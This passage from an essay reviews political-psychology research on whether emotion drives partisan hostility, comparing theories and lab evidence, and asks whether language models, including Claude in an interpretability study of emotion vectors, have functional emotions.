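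The prediction depends on whether wanting one's party to win counts as an emotion. If it doesn't, and the judge loses only anger and enthusiasm, she still wants Democrats to win. That gives her a motive to believe the worst of the Republican and to excuse the Democrat. Huddy and Bankert describe partisans with this motive as scrutinizing unwelcome arguments far more than welcome ones. Her penalty for the Republican and bonus for the Democrat would shrink but not disappear. Threat could still increase the penalty by giving her more to defend, and further thought might only give her better arguments for her side.

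If the judge also has no wish to win, she would judge the parties only instrumentally, by comparing their records and policies. The label "Republican" would lower her rating only if it were evidence of something relevant about the senator. She could also weigh the evidence evenly. But she wouldn't necessarily become neutral, because a person can calmly conclude that one party is much worse than the other.

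The theory is better at explaining who campaigns than how harshly people judge. A Democrat who lost their enthusiasm might stop canvassing but still rate a Republican senator just as low.

If emotion links identity to hostility, strong and weak identifiers should differ less in how harshly they react to threats when they lack emotion, which suggests a further test. Among people, the link between identity and hostility is already loose. Bankert and Zingher (2026) measured hostility with feeling thermometers, ratings of partisans' traits and questions about social distance, and found wide variation even among the strongest partisans. Mackie and Smith report that, for emotions people felt as party members in general, without any particular threat, the strength of the identity correlated at about 0.5 with positive emotions and near zero with negative ones. Strong identity can therefore bring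 a large bonus without a large penalty, and a lack of emotion need not affect the two equally.

### A good or bad tag in memory

Hot cognition is the idea that people store an evaluation, or tag, with each political concept they have judged before. Lodge and Taber (2005), in *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues*, describe memory as a network in which "Republican" is linked to other concepts and to "good" or "bad". Reading the word activates the concept, and the activation spreads along these links within a fraction of a second, so the evaluation comes to mind before the person has time to deliberate.

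To test this, they showed participants a political name or term for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100. Then a word such as "rainbow" or "toothache" appeared, and participants pressed a button to classify it as positive or negative. Participants answered faster when the word matched their attitude to the political term. For example, someone who disliked Bush was quicker to classify "toothache" as negative after seeing his name. Conscious expectations take about half a second to form, so an effect after 300 milliseconds suggests an automatic process. The effect appeared for leaders, groups and issues when people's attitudes were strong and one-sided, but not when they were weak or mixed.

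In the senator's case, the Democrat's negative tag for "Republican" comes to mind first and biases her later reasoning. She readily accepts the accusation, then looks for flaws in the senator's explanation that an assistant made a billing error. If he were a Democrat, she would look for flaws in the accusation and readily accept his explanation. The party tag thus creates a penalty for Republicans and a bonus for Democrats by changing how she reads the same evidence.

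Here it is unclear which step is emotional. If the judge loses the tags, the automatic penalty and bonus disappear, although she may still hold unfavorable beliefs about Republicans. If she loses only the feeling and keeps the tags, almost nothing changes, because the tag still arrives first and biases her reading of the evidence. Threat could also enlarge the penalty, since in Lodge and Taber's network context can change an evaluation by activating other concepts. In their example, a person sees "business" more favorably after thinking about "jobs" than after thinking about "greed". News of a dangerous Republican majority could work the same way.

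A language model could acquire such tags from text. If its training text often puts "Republican" near words for bad things, the model can store that association without feeling anything. The word-association study by Abramski and colleagues also relied on spreading activation. Lodge and Taber trace the hot cognition hypothesis to a 1963 chapter by Robert Abelson called "Computer simulation of 'hot' cognition".

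Lodge and Taber might resist this reading. They argue that purely cognitive models can't readily explain their results, because "Bush" and "toothache" have no obvious connection in meaning. In *The Rationalizing Voter*, they also call the tag "felt positivity or negativity". But two unrelated words can share the property of being bad, and a network can store that property as information. The reaction times show that people made the evaluation quickly, which doesn't establish that they felt anything. *The Rationalizing Voter* also allows that these attitudes can exist outside awareness. Hot cognition therefore supports the missing-emotion explanation less than intergroup emotions theory does, because the part that produces the bias is the easiest for a language model to copy.

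It also suggests another reason a model might judge out-groups mildly. A model learns from writing by both Democrats and Republicans, so it may associate each party with both good and bad. People with mixed attitudes of this kind showed no automatic bias. A model with mixed associations could therefore treat the two senators alike, whether or not it had emotions.

More thinking wouldn't necessarily make a judge with one-sided tags less biased. Lodge and Taber find the strongest bias among knowledgeable people with strong attitudes, who are best at arguing against facts they dislike. Their participants struggled to assess political arguments dispassionately even when they tried to be fair. On this account, a judge asked to reason first may apply the same penalty and justify it at greater length.

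### Habit, anger and anxiety

Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen base affective intelligence theory, set out in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), on the observation that voters mostly rely on habit. People usually judge politicians as they have before, and reconsider only when their emotions prompt them to. Two systems control whether they do. The disposition system runs familiar routines, which enthusiasm reinforces. When the surveillance system detects a new threat, anxiety interrupts the routine and makes the person think again.

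Anger has the opposite effect from anxiety. A Heterodox Academy essay on the theory describes anger as a response to noxious threats, one that keeps people relying on habit and tradition. *Civic Engagements* (MacKuen, Wolak and colleagues, 2010) similarly argues that people move between partisan solidarity and open-minded deliberation, depending on their anxiety and aversion.

A Democrat who reads another story about a corrupt Republican senator may find it familiar and infuriating, and condemn him as she has condemned others, without reading to the end. A less familiar story could make her anxious instead, such as one in which records suggest that someone forged the senator's expenses and could target politicians of any party. She then reads carefully and may decide that he did nothing wrong.

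A judge without emotion would lack both the anger that protects the habit and the anxiety that interrupts it. If the judge had already acquired a habit of marking Republicans down, the habit would continue. Suppose, using invented figures, that the habit takes 15 points off the senator's score on a 100-point scale, and that an anxious reader who checked the details would take off only 5. The judge who can't become anxious would still take off 15, which is harsher than the anxious human. This is a problem for the missing-emotion explanation, which predicts a milder judgment.

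The comparison with an angry human is less clear. If anger only holds people to their habits, an angry reader also takes off 15 points, and removing her anger would not change that. If anger also adds hostility, as in intergroup emotions theory, removing it would make her judgment milder. Affective intelligence theory is mainly about when people rely on habit, so it supports the first possibility more directly.

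The in-group bonus would also survive as a habit, but it might be weaker, because enthusiasm helps to maintain habits. *The Weight of Passion* points out that the theory is ambiguous about the role of enthusiasm. In one part, enthusiasm results from successful behavior and strengthens the habit for next time. In another, it seems to trigger the habit in a new situation. If so, a judge without enthusiasm might rely less on party from the start.

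An experiment in *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* supports the basic contrast. Researchers induced emotions in a national sample of American adults in 2013 and asked what they liked and disliked about Barack Obama. Anxious respondents recalled more current considerations, while enthusiastic respondents recalled more long-standing ones. This shows that anxiety can change what comes to mind, but not that it makes people fair to their opponents.

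*Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship* disputes that further step. It argues that anxious people look for trustworthy experts, but that partisanship influences whom they consider an expert. An anxious Democrat might consult a Democratic prosecutor about the senator and remain just as partisan. If so, a judge who never became anxious would lose little fairness, and the two readers in the invented example might both take off 15 points.

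According to affective intelligence theory, deliberation is the best remedy for the out-group penalty, but a judge without anxiety has no emotional reason to start deliberating. Someone could instead tell the judge to examine the records before answering. Language models can do this on request, so they may not need anxiety to deliberate.

### Where the predictions differ

Researchers could test the disagreement over deliberation by giving the senator story to people and models, asking half of each to reason first, and comparing the penalties. Affective intelligence theory implies that real reconsideration should reduce the penalty, while hot cognition implies that one-sided tags should persist despite it. The models in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues judged more mildly when they reasoned first, which fits affective intelligence theory better, though they may just have been more confident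 of the right answer.

Researchers could also vary the threat to the judge's party. If a model playing a Democrat judged Republicans more harshly when they were about to win, it might have a state that works like anger. The harsher judgments could equally come from an appraisal of the danger, more negative associations with Republicans, or imitation of what threatened Democrats tend to write. If the threat had no effect, that would be consistent with a lack of emotion, but also with a weak attachment to the party.

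Unlike the imaginary judge, a language model may have learned appraisals, tags and habits from human text without the feelings behind them. The more of the out-group penalty these can produce, the less a lack of emotion can explain a model's mildness.

The table gives the predictions for a judge who still has a party and lacks only the step named in the first column. Hot cognition and expressive partisanship have two rows each because their predictions depend on what counts as emotion.

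| Account and what is missing | Out-group penalty | Does threat still enlarge it? | In-group bonus | Effect of deliberation | Support for the missing-emotion explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergroup emotions: group-based emotion | Shrinks, especially for punishment | Less, through appraisal alone | Shrinks, perhaps more than the penalty | Can reduce the penalty by changing the appraisal | Strongest |
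| Expressive partisanship: anger and enthusiasm | Shrinks but survives | Somewhat, because the wish to win remains | Shrinks but survives | May defend the party | Moderate |
| Expressive partisanship: the wish to win as well | Only what records and policies justify | Only if the threat is relevant to policy | Only what records and policies justify | Can be even-handed | Strong, if a wish counts as emotion |
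| Hot cognition: feeling, with the tag kept | Stays | Yes, through associations | Stays | May strengthen the bias | Little or none |
| Hot cognition: the tag itself | Automatic part vanishes | Only through beliefs | Automatic part vanishes | Less biased from the start | Strong, if models lack such tags |
| Affective intelligence: anger, anxiety and enthusiasm | Stays at its habitual level, possibly above an anxious person's | No emotional effect in either direction | Survives as a habit, perhaps weaker | Reduces the penalty if something else prompts it | Weak, and possibly contrary |

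## How much of human partisan hostility is emotion?

The emotion-based theories describe where emotion enters a partisan's judgment, but not how much it contributes. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of the out-group penalty would disappear without emotion. Measuring it would take an experiment that dulled partisans' emotions and then had them judge the same actors with and without party labels.

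Political scientists have measured partisan hostility in detail but disagree about whether their measures capture emotion at all. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how people judge others when their emotions are weakened or provoked. In most of these studies, the people being judged were racial groups or strangers who had treated the participants unfairly.

### The size of the penalty

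*Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (Iyengar and Westwood, 2015) reports four experiments on how Americans treat supporters of the other party. The first tested how quickly people connect a party with good or bad words. About 2,000 adults sorted party symbols and words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" by pressing one of two keys. In some rounds the Democratic symbols shared a key with the good words, and in others the Republican symbols did. People respond faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. On a scale from −2 to 2, Republicans averaged 0.27 in favor of Republicans, Democrats averaged 0.23 in favor of Democrats, and independents were close to zero.

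Supporters of the two parties were 0.95 standard deviations apart on this test, compared with 0.61 for black and white participants on a version about race. Iyengar and Westwood conclude that hostile feelings toward the other party are automatic. The test shows a fast association, but as with Lodge and Taber's reaction times, speed doesn't establish that participants felt anything.

The same people also filled in feeling thermometers, on which the parties' supporters were 1.72 standard deviations apart. Iyengar and Westwood suggest that thinking adds to polarization instead of restraining it, which would be odd if partisan hostility were mostly a gut reaction. But reaction times may be noisier than thermometer answers, and noise shrinks a standardized distance. The two measures correlated at 0.42, so the reaction-time measure accounted for only 17.5% of the variation in thermometer answers.

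In the second experiment, 1,021 people helped award a scholarship to one of two high school seniors. Some chose between the president of the Young Democrats and the president of the Young Republicans, and others between a black student and a white one. The students' grades were either equal or half a point apart. About 80% of partisans chose the student from their own party. When the student from the other party had better grades, Democrats chose that student only 30% of the time and Republicans only 15%. In the race version, majorities of both black and white participants chose the black student. Because participants had to pick one of the two, the partisan result could come from favoring one's own side, punishing the other, or both.

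The last two experiments used money. In the dictator game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger. In the trust game, the experimenters triple whatever the player gives, and the stranger can send some of it back. When 814 people played with strangers whose party and race varied, Democrats and Republicans in the dictator game both gave 68 cents more to members of their own party, and race made almost no difference. The final experiment, with 1,252 people, added a stranger with no party label, so it could separate the bonus from the penalty:

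| Game | In-group bonus | Out-group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $0.67 | $0.63 |
| Trust | $0.30 | $0.63 |

Iyengar and Westwood conclude that hostility to the other party matters more than favoritism toward one's own. The trust game results support this, but in the dictator game the bonus for members of a player's own party was as large as the penalty for members of the other. The dictator game is arguably the better test of dislike, because the player gets nothing back. In the trust game, a player with no ill will might still give less to a stranger who seems unlikely to return the money.

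The penalty was the same size in both games, which suggests that it comes more from dislike than from calculation. The dislike may be weak, though, because a player who gives an opponent 63 cents less keeps the 63 cents, whereas the bonus costs the player money. Dislike can also be a settled opinion as well as an emotion. The experiments measured associations, ratings and choices, so they show how big the penalty is but not what causes it.

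### What a thermometer measures

Bert Bakker and Yphtach Lelkes made this objection to the whole field in 2024, arguing that political scientists had largely defined affective polarization by the survey questions they already had and had made little use of psychological research on emotion. On a fuller definition, an emotion is a short-lived response that involves the body, facial expression and an urge to act, as well as a conscious experience. Feeling thermometers record only a conscious judgment. Trait ratings are even further from emotion, since a Democrat who calls Republicans closed-minded is stating a belief about them, whatever she feels.

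Bakker and Lelkes then helped test the thermometer in *Beyond Valence* (Kasper, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 1,000 people each in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Valence* asked how positive or negative people's feelings about each party were (valence) and, separately, how mild or intense those feelings were (arousal). Dutch respondents also filled in ordinary thermometers later in the survey. Their thermometer and valence answers correlated at 0.90, so the two questions are nearly interchangeable. This doesn't prove that either one measures a feeling, because someone could answer both with an unemotional evaluation.

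The pattern for arousal was different. People who liked a party usually reported fairly intense feelings about it, but people who disliked a party fell into two groups, one strongly negative and worked up, the other just as negative but with very mild feelings. Dislike was most likely to be intense toward the Dutch PVV, Reform UK or the US Republicans. People who rated the parties further apart also tended to report more arousal overall, but the correlation was only 0.18 in the Netherlands, 0.29 in the UK and 0.26 in the US.

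People with strong dislikes but mild feelings are the closest human counterpart to the imaginary partisan without emotion, and their ratings are no milder. If their reports are accurate, people don't need to feel strong emotion while making a harsh judgment, though they may have needed to feel it earlier. Someone who was furious at a party ten years ago could have kept the low opinion after the anger faded. Affective intelligence theory would predict this if the opinion had become a habit.

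Arousal was more closely tied to what people do. In the Netherlands, people who reported more arousal took part in politics more, while the distance between their party ratings had no clear link to participation. In the UK, both were linked to participation, but arousal more strongly. This fits intergroup emotions theory, which predicts that emotion drives action more than it drives harsh ratings. The American results fit less well. Arousal was not linked to support for political violence, and approval of anti-democratic acts by one's own leaders was linked to the distance between party ratings but not to arousal.

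All of this relies on people's own reports of how intense their feelings are. Physiological studies instead measure sweat on the skin, which rises with arousal, and tiny contractions of the muscle above the eyebrow, which people use to frown. In a Dutch laboratory study from 2021, Bakker, Gijs Schumacher and Matthijs Rooduijn found that political messages made people sweat more than they did at rest. Messages people disagreed with made them frown more than messages they agreed with, but didn't consistently make them sweat more or change their heart rate.

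Other laboratories have had mixed results. Some found that people showed more arousal in response to information about the other party than about their own, and several found no difference when people looked at politicians or party logos. Facial reactions to the other side are somewhat better established, although two studies found none. People's reported feelings are also only weakly related to their bodily responses. In the 2021 study, reported anger and frowning each independently predicted changes in opinion. A partisan can therefore show a negative reaction on one measure and not on another, and it isn't obvious which measure counts as the emotion.

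Two replies to Bakker and Lelkes argue that researchers should study particular emotions, not only valence and arousal. Von Scheve (2024), in *Putting Emotions into Affective Polarization*, points out that anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, but people who are angry at the other side see it as offensive, while people who fear it see it as dangerous. He also argues that partisan hostility is always about someone, unlike affect in the narrow sense, which isn't about anything. Halperin, Kretchner and colleagues (2024), in *The affective gap*, propose that disappointment describes affective polarization better than hatred, which is commonly assumed to underlie it. If they are right, the emotional part of the penalty may be milder than the word "hostility" suggests, because people are usually disappointed in those they expected better of.

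Kasper and colleagues tested these ideas on their British sample by asking about specific emotions. Valence and arousal together explained 73% of the variation in anger toward the parties, 62% in fear and 50% in disappointment, and valence accounted for most of this. Disappointment, which psychologists often describe as a low-arousal emotion, was about as negative and intense as anger and fear. The respondents may have had a general bad feeling about a party and agreed to whichever word the survey offered. That would make surveys a poor way to determine which emotion partisans feel, but it doesn't refute von Scheve, because two emotions can be equally unpleasant and intense and still involve seeing the other side differently.

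Reported dislike and reported emotion go together. In surveys by Berntzen and colleagues (2024), disliking the most distant party correlated with anger at it at 0.52 in Britain and 0.34 in Norway. Squaring these correlations shows that dislike and anger share 27% of their variation in Britain and 12% in Norway. This suggests that the two are far from identical, but it doesn't show how much anger contributes to dislike, since dislike can also cause anger.

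The philosopher Manuel Almagro suggested in a Cardiff University essay that feeling thermometers mostly record evaluations. He still calls those evaluations affective because he doesn't limit the word to emotions. He adds that "emotion" is ambiguous too. Gilbert Ryle noted in 1949 that it covers episodes of feeling, passing moods, and lasting inclinations such as patriotism. A person who reports cold feelings toward conservatives could mean any of these.

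A judge could be inclined to mark down conservatives and argue with them without ever having an episode of anger. Whether that judge lacks emotion depends on how emotion is defined, because the inclination itself might count as a functional emotion.

### Disagreement, stereotypes and cheering

Several accounts explain partisan hostility without mentioning emotion. One is that people dislike the other party because they disagree with its policies. In *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, Orr and Huber (2020) tested this with short descriptions of fictional people. A participant might read about a South Carolinian who enjoys watching sports, is a Democrat and wants to make guns easier to buy. The researchers varied the person's party and policy position independently, and sometimes left one out.

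When participants saw only a person's party or only their policy position, sharing the party raised warmth 71% as much as sharing the position did. When they saw both, the effect of party fell by about 52% and the effect of policy by only about 10%. For example, if a shared policy position alone raised warmth by 10 points, a shared party alone would raise it by about 7. With both shown, policy would still add 9 points, but party only about 3.4. On average, participants were warmer toward a member of the other party who agreed with them than toward a member of their own party who didn't.

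This seems to show that about half of the party gap is about policy. But a policy position also signals party loyalty. A Democrat who reads about another Democrat with relaxed views on guns may disagree with the view, or may conclude that this person isn't much of a Democrat. Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, separated policy disagreement from judgments of party loyalty by including policies that people don't associate with either party. Learning someone's position on one of these reduced the effect of party on thermometer ratings by only about a third, while learning a position that people do associate with a party nearly eliminated it. When the researchers randomly tied the neutral policies to a party, those policies had the same effect as the partisan ones.

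Dias and Lelkes conclude that identity is the main source of partisan hostility, though they also found that policy preferences had a larger total effect on thermometer ratings than party did. Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023) question this conclusion in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, arguing that it is hard to change what people believe about someone's party identity without also changing what they believe about that person's policies. When loyalty and policy agreement conflicted, partisans in their study cared much more about policy agreement.

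This dispute is about what people are hostile to, and settling it wouldn't show whether the hostility is emotional. A person can be furious at a neighbor for opposing abortion rights but quite calm about which party the neighbor votes for. So we can't treat the third or half of the gap that policy explains as the non-emotional share and the rest as the emotional share.

There is some evidence on whether party attachment or policy disagreement is the more emotional part of partisan hostility, but it conflicts. In experiments by Huddy and colleagues, threats to a party's electoral chances provoked stronger emotions than threats to its policies, which suggests that policy disagreement is less emotional. But Bankert and Zingher found that ideology separates hostile partisans from tolerant ones better than party attachment does. In their 2024 sample, the strength of people's party identity was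 almost uncorrelated with how coldly they rated the other party (0.04). Among strong partisans, those at the ideological extremes rated the other party about 12 degrees colder than moderates did. Strong views on abortion and government services also went with colder ratings, while strong views on immigration did not.

A second explanation is that people misjudge what their typical opponent is like. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, asked Americans to describe the typical supporter of each party and compared the answers with what supporters said about themselves. Participants thought that 49% of the other side were both strongly ideological and constantly talking about politics, while the true figure in the sample was 14%.

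The researchers then had about 4,000 people rate members of the other party, and varied how they described them. These were the average thermometer ratings for three of the descriptions:

| Member of the other party | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative, often talks about politics | 32 |
| Moderate, occasionally talks about politics | 47 |
| Moderate, rarely talks about politics | 56 |

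When participants read only "Republicans" or "Democrats", their ratings were close to those for the talkative ideologues. The most common kind of partisan is a moderate who talks about politics now and then, so the standard question makes people look about 15 degrees colder toward typical opponents than they are. If 50 degrees counts as neutral, that is most of the distance between neutral and 32. *Who Do You Loathe Study* adds that thermometer ratings of "the Democratic Party" include dislike of its leaders and so exaggerate dislike of its ordinary supporters.

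Participants' ratings of opponents depended more on how often the opponents talked about politics than on how extreme they were. Describing opponents as people who rarely talk about politics raised their ratings by 19 degrees on average. Participants also preferred members of their own party who rarely talked about politics, so part of the apparent hostility toward opponents is a dislike of political talk in general.

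Druckman and colleagues insist that the hostility is real in people who believe they are rating a typical opponent, and a false belief can cause real anger. But the experiment shows that ratings depend heavily on the kind of opponent people imagine. A judge without emotions who had formed the same image from the news might rate "Republicans" just as coldly. A language model could easily be such a judge, because models learn partly from news stories and social media posts, which overrepresent extreme partisans.

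The third account is that people exaggerate their hostility in surveys because doing so has no consequences. Fiorina (2024) imagines two friends drinking beer together at a baseball game, one in a Giants jersey and the other in a Dodgers jersey. Asked to rate the other team's fans on a feeling thermometer, each would probably answer zero, the coldest rating. That answer is a way of cheering for their own team, and it overstates the hostility in how they treat each other.

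Researchers have mostly studied such cheering on questions of fact, such as whether unemployment has risen. They pay people for correct answers, or ask them to be honest, and see whether Democrats' and Republicans' answers move closer together. Across 44 American studies, these methods shrank the gap between the parties by about a quarter, from 19% of the scale to 14%. The effect varies a lot by topic. Around the 2024 election, paying for accuracy cut the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by roughly 70%.

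These figures don't apply directly to hostility, because there is no correct answer to how much one likes Republicans. Even on factual questions, paying people may make them think harder and less selectively, rather than getting them to admit what they believed all along. In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman consider the evidence for deliberate insincerity limited and ambiguous.

Other findings also suggest that ratings overstate how hostilely people would act. *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context* reports two studies, with 1,354 partisans in total, in which even those who saw the largest moral gap between the parties were reluctant to commit a mildly hostile act. In Bankert and Zingher's sample, people rated the other party's supporters at 24 degrees on average but expressed only a modest wish to avoid them as friends or colleagues. The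 results of the money games are harder to dismiss as partisan cheering because players' choices affected how much money they kept, but the sums were small.

The available figures for the three accounts are:

| Account | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy disagreement (Orr and Huber) | Added a policy position | Effect of party fell by about 52% |
| Policy disagreement (Dias and Lelkes) | Added a position not tied to either party | Effect of party fell by about a third |
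| Wrong opponents in mind (Druckman and colleagues) | Described a typical opponent instead of a talkative ideologue | Ratings rose from 32 to 47 degrees |
| Cheering | Paid for accuracy or asked for honesty | Partisan gap on questions of fact fell by about a quarter |

Adding these up and attributing the rest to emotion would be a mistake because the accounts overlap. Someone who pictures an extreme opponent also pictures more disagreement. Emotion could also be part of the first two accounts, since both disagreement and stereotypes can make people angry. Only cheering directly reduces the amount of hostility that emotion has to explain.

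### Provoking and dulling emotion

Experiments that change people's emotions are better evidence of cause and effect, and the clearest result concerns anger. In two 2004 experiments, David DeSteno and colleagues sorted people into minimal groups, put them in an angry, sad or neutral state, and measured their automatic attitudes to the two groups. Each experiment used a different reaction-time test. In both, the angry participants were biased against the out-group, while the sad and neutral participants showed no bias.

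So anger can create a bias against people with whom one has no history. Sadness is also unpleasant but didn't have this effect, so a bad mood isn't enough. This supports von Scheve's case for studying particular emotions. But the experiments show only that anger is sufficient for this kind of bias, while the missing-emotion explanation requires that anger also be necessary, or at least responsible for much of the penalty. In Tajfel's original experiments, people favored their own minimal group when dividing rewards even though nobody had made them angry first.

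Reducing emotion more directly tests whether it is necessary for hostility. In a double-blind study in 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, a heart drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. The drug lowered heart rate and eliminated automatic racial bias on a test much like Iyengar and Westwood's, but had no detectable effect on openly stated racial attitudes or mood.

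This is the best evidence that dulling the body's arousal can reduce a group bias, but the drug reduced bias in reaction times and had no detectable effect on stated attitudes. A language model's rating of a politician is more like a stated attitude than a reaction time. The volunteers also reported no change in mood, so the drug may have acted on a process they didn't feel. However, the sample was small. With 18 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation, so this one could have missed a moderate effect on stated attitudes.

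People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are unusually friendly and show little fear of strangers. In 2010, Andreia Santos and colleagues compared 20 white children who had the syndrome with 20 white children who didn't. They told the children short stories about good and bad characters and asked them to pick out each character from pictures of people with lighter or darker skin. The children without the syndrome tended to match the good characters with lighter skin and the bad ones with darker skin. The children with the syndrome didn't show this racial bias, but they held the same stereotypes about boys and girls as the other children.

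The gender result makes it unlikely that the children had misunderstood the task. Santos and colleagues inferred that racial stereotypes, unlike gender stereotypes, depend on social fear. But Williams syndrome also affects intelligence and how children spend time with other people, so fear isn't the only difference between the groups. These children also don't lack emotion in general. Many are anxious about things other than people, and they are often unusually warm. Their lack of racial bias might come as much from the extra warmth as from the missing fear.

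However, a study of brain damage suggests that racial bias may not depend on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people learn and express fear. Earlier brain scans had shown that white people with more automatic racial bias also had stronger amygdala responses to black faces. In 2003, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues tested a patient whose amygdala was damaged on both sides of the brain. The patient showed as much automatic bias as people without brain damage and openly stated similar attitudes.

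One patient can't show what usually happens, but the case does show that the bias doesn't always require an intact amygdala. This is hard to reconcile with the propranolol result if both involve the same emotional process, but it fits more easily with the findings on Williams syndrome. Children who never fear strangers may never acquire a racial bias, while an adult who loses some capacity for fear may keep a bias learned long before. On that reading, emotion does more to form a prejudice than to maintain it, and a language model learns from text written by people whose prejudices have already formed.

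The remaining studies are about punishment and did not involve groups. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people turn down very unequal offers, giving up money to punish the proposer, and researchers often attribute this to anger.

In 2011, Katarina Gospic and colleagues had 35 people play the game in a brain scanner after taking either a placebo or oxazepam, a tranquilizer. The oxazepam group rejected fewer unfair offers and showed a weaker amygdala response to them, but still said the offers were unfair. The drug seems to have reduced punishment without changing people's judgment of the offers, as intergroup emotions theory would predict. Someone with dulled emotions might therefore condemn a rival as severely as anyone else would, but punish them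 less. If so, the missing-emotion explanation would work better for experiments in which models can punish someone than for those in which they only give ratings.

Damage to another part of the brain had the opposite effect. People with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, often show little guilt, embarrassment or compassion. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had seven such patients play the ultimatum game. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than both healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

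The difference may not come from emotion alone. In 2009, Laura Moretti and colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage rejected more unfair offers when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when they could see the cash in front of them. That suggests the patients had trouble appreciating the value of money they couldn't see, so rejecting an offer to punish someone would feel like giving up less. They also tend to be irritable and quick to anger when frustrated. Their emotions are therefore more unbalanced than absent, since they still feel anger but have lost much of what normally restrains it.

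Still, the patients show why less emotion doesn't have to mean milder judgments. Anger and contempt make people judge more harshly, while compassion, guilt and fear of the consequences restrain them, so losing only the restraining emotions should make judgments harsher. A judge without any emotions would lose both kinds, and none of these experiments shows which loss would matter more.

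## Do language models have states that work like emotions?

Whether a language model lacks emotions depends partly on what an emotion is, which psychologists and philosophers disagree about. The disagreement rarely matters for people, because a frightened person usually has everything the theories require: a pounding heart, a belief that something is dangerous, an urge to run and the concept of fear. A language model could have some of these without the others.

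### What an emotion requires

William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Someone who meets a bear trembles first, and her fear is her awareness of the trembling. In the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's modern version of this idea, an emotion is a pattern of changes in the body and a feeling is the brain's perception of them. The brain can sometimes skip the bodily changes and alter its map of the body as if the heart had really sped up.

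On James's theory, a program without a body has no emotions, even if it writes angry text. Damasio's shortcut doesn't obviously change that, because it relies on a map that the brain keeps to regulate a living body. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building machines that would have to maintain their own vulnerable bodies, as Zare (2026) recounts in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Such a machine would have a stake in avoiding damage that a chatbot lacks when it processes a story about damage.

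Language models have no heart, gut or other internal organs, so people who call partisan hostility "visceral" sometimes conclude that a machine can't have it. That follows only if emotions consist of perceived bodily changes, which many researchers doubt. In 1927 the physiologist Walter Cannon objected that the internal organs react slowly and in much the same way in fear as in rage, and that animals still behaved emotionally after surgery had disconnected these organs from the brain.

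Even if James was right, the missing-emotion explanation works only if bodily reactions make people's judgments harsher. The propranolol study gives only limited support for this, since the drug didn't detectably change the attitudes people stated openly.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event in light of her own concerns. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, list some of the questions she answers, such as whether the event is new, whether it matters to her, whether she can control it and who caused it. The same event can frighten one person and excite another because they answer these questions differently. This evaluation doesn't require a body, but it does require concerns. Although a model can work out that losing an election is bad for Democrats, it is less clear that the model has concerns of its own.

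The philosopher Andrea Scarantino describes emotions as states that take priority in controlling action. An angry person may drop what she was doing to confront whoever offended her, even when she would do better to wait. A system without a body could meet this condition if it acts and one of its internal states can override its other goals.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs an emotion by using a learned concept to make sense of bodily sensations. A churning stomach might become fear before an exam or disgust after a bad meal. A model trained on human writing has many emotion concepts but no bodily sensations to interpret, so on this theory it has only part of what an emotion requires.

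Researchers can look inside a model to see whether it has states that respond to the meaning of events and change what the model does. That is most of what a functional emotion requires, though such evidence can't settle which theory is right.

### How researchers looked for emotions in Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the most detailed study of this kind in April 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models when the research began.

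A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each of its many layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, and these lists determine what it writes next. An emotion vector is a direction in this internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. The researchers found the vectors in four steps:

1. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "vindictive".
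2. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue, thoughts, circumstances and physical sensations.
3. The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its activity over all the stories about one emotion. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. Then they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about that one.
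4. They removed patterns that were also prominent when Claude processed emotionally neutral conversations, since those patterns probably had little to do with emotion.

In step 3, if the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for angry stories and (3, 2) for all stories, the anger vector would be the difference, (2, 0). The more a new text raised the first number, the more it would count as activating that vector.

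The stories often mention hot faces and shaking hands, so Claude's anger vector is based partly on descriptions of a body, which Claude doesn't have.

A vector built this way might only detect emotional vocabulary, so the researchers tested it on other material. In one test, a user told Claude about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, the user cheerfully reported that the pain had gone and asked for more pills. Although the user's words expressed relief, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so something in the model had responded to the danger, as an appraisal would.

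The researchers also checked whose emotion the vectors represent. They wrote messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the activity at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply. The two readings were only weakly correlated (0.11), so Claude's activity doesn't merely echo the user's mood. The reading just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

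### What happened when they changed the vectors

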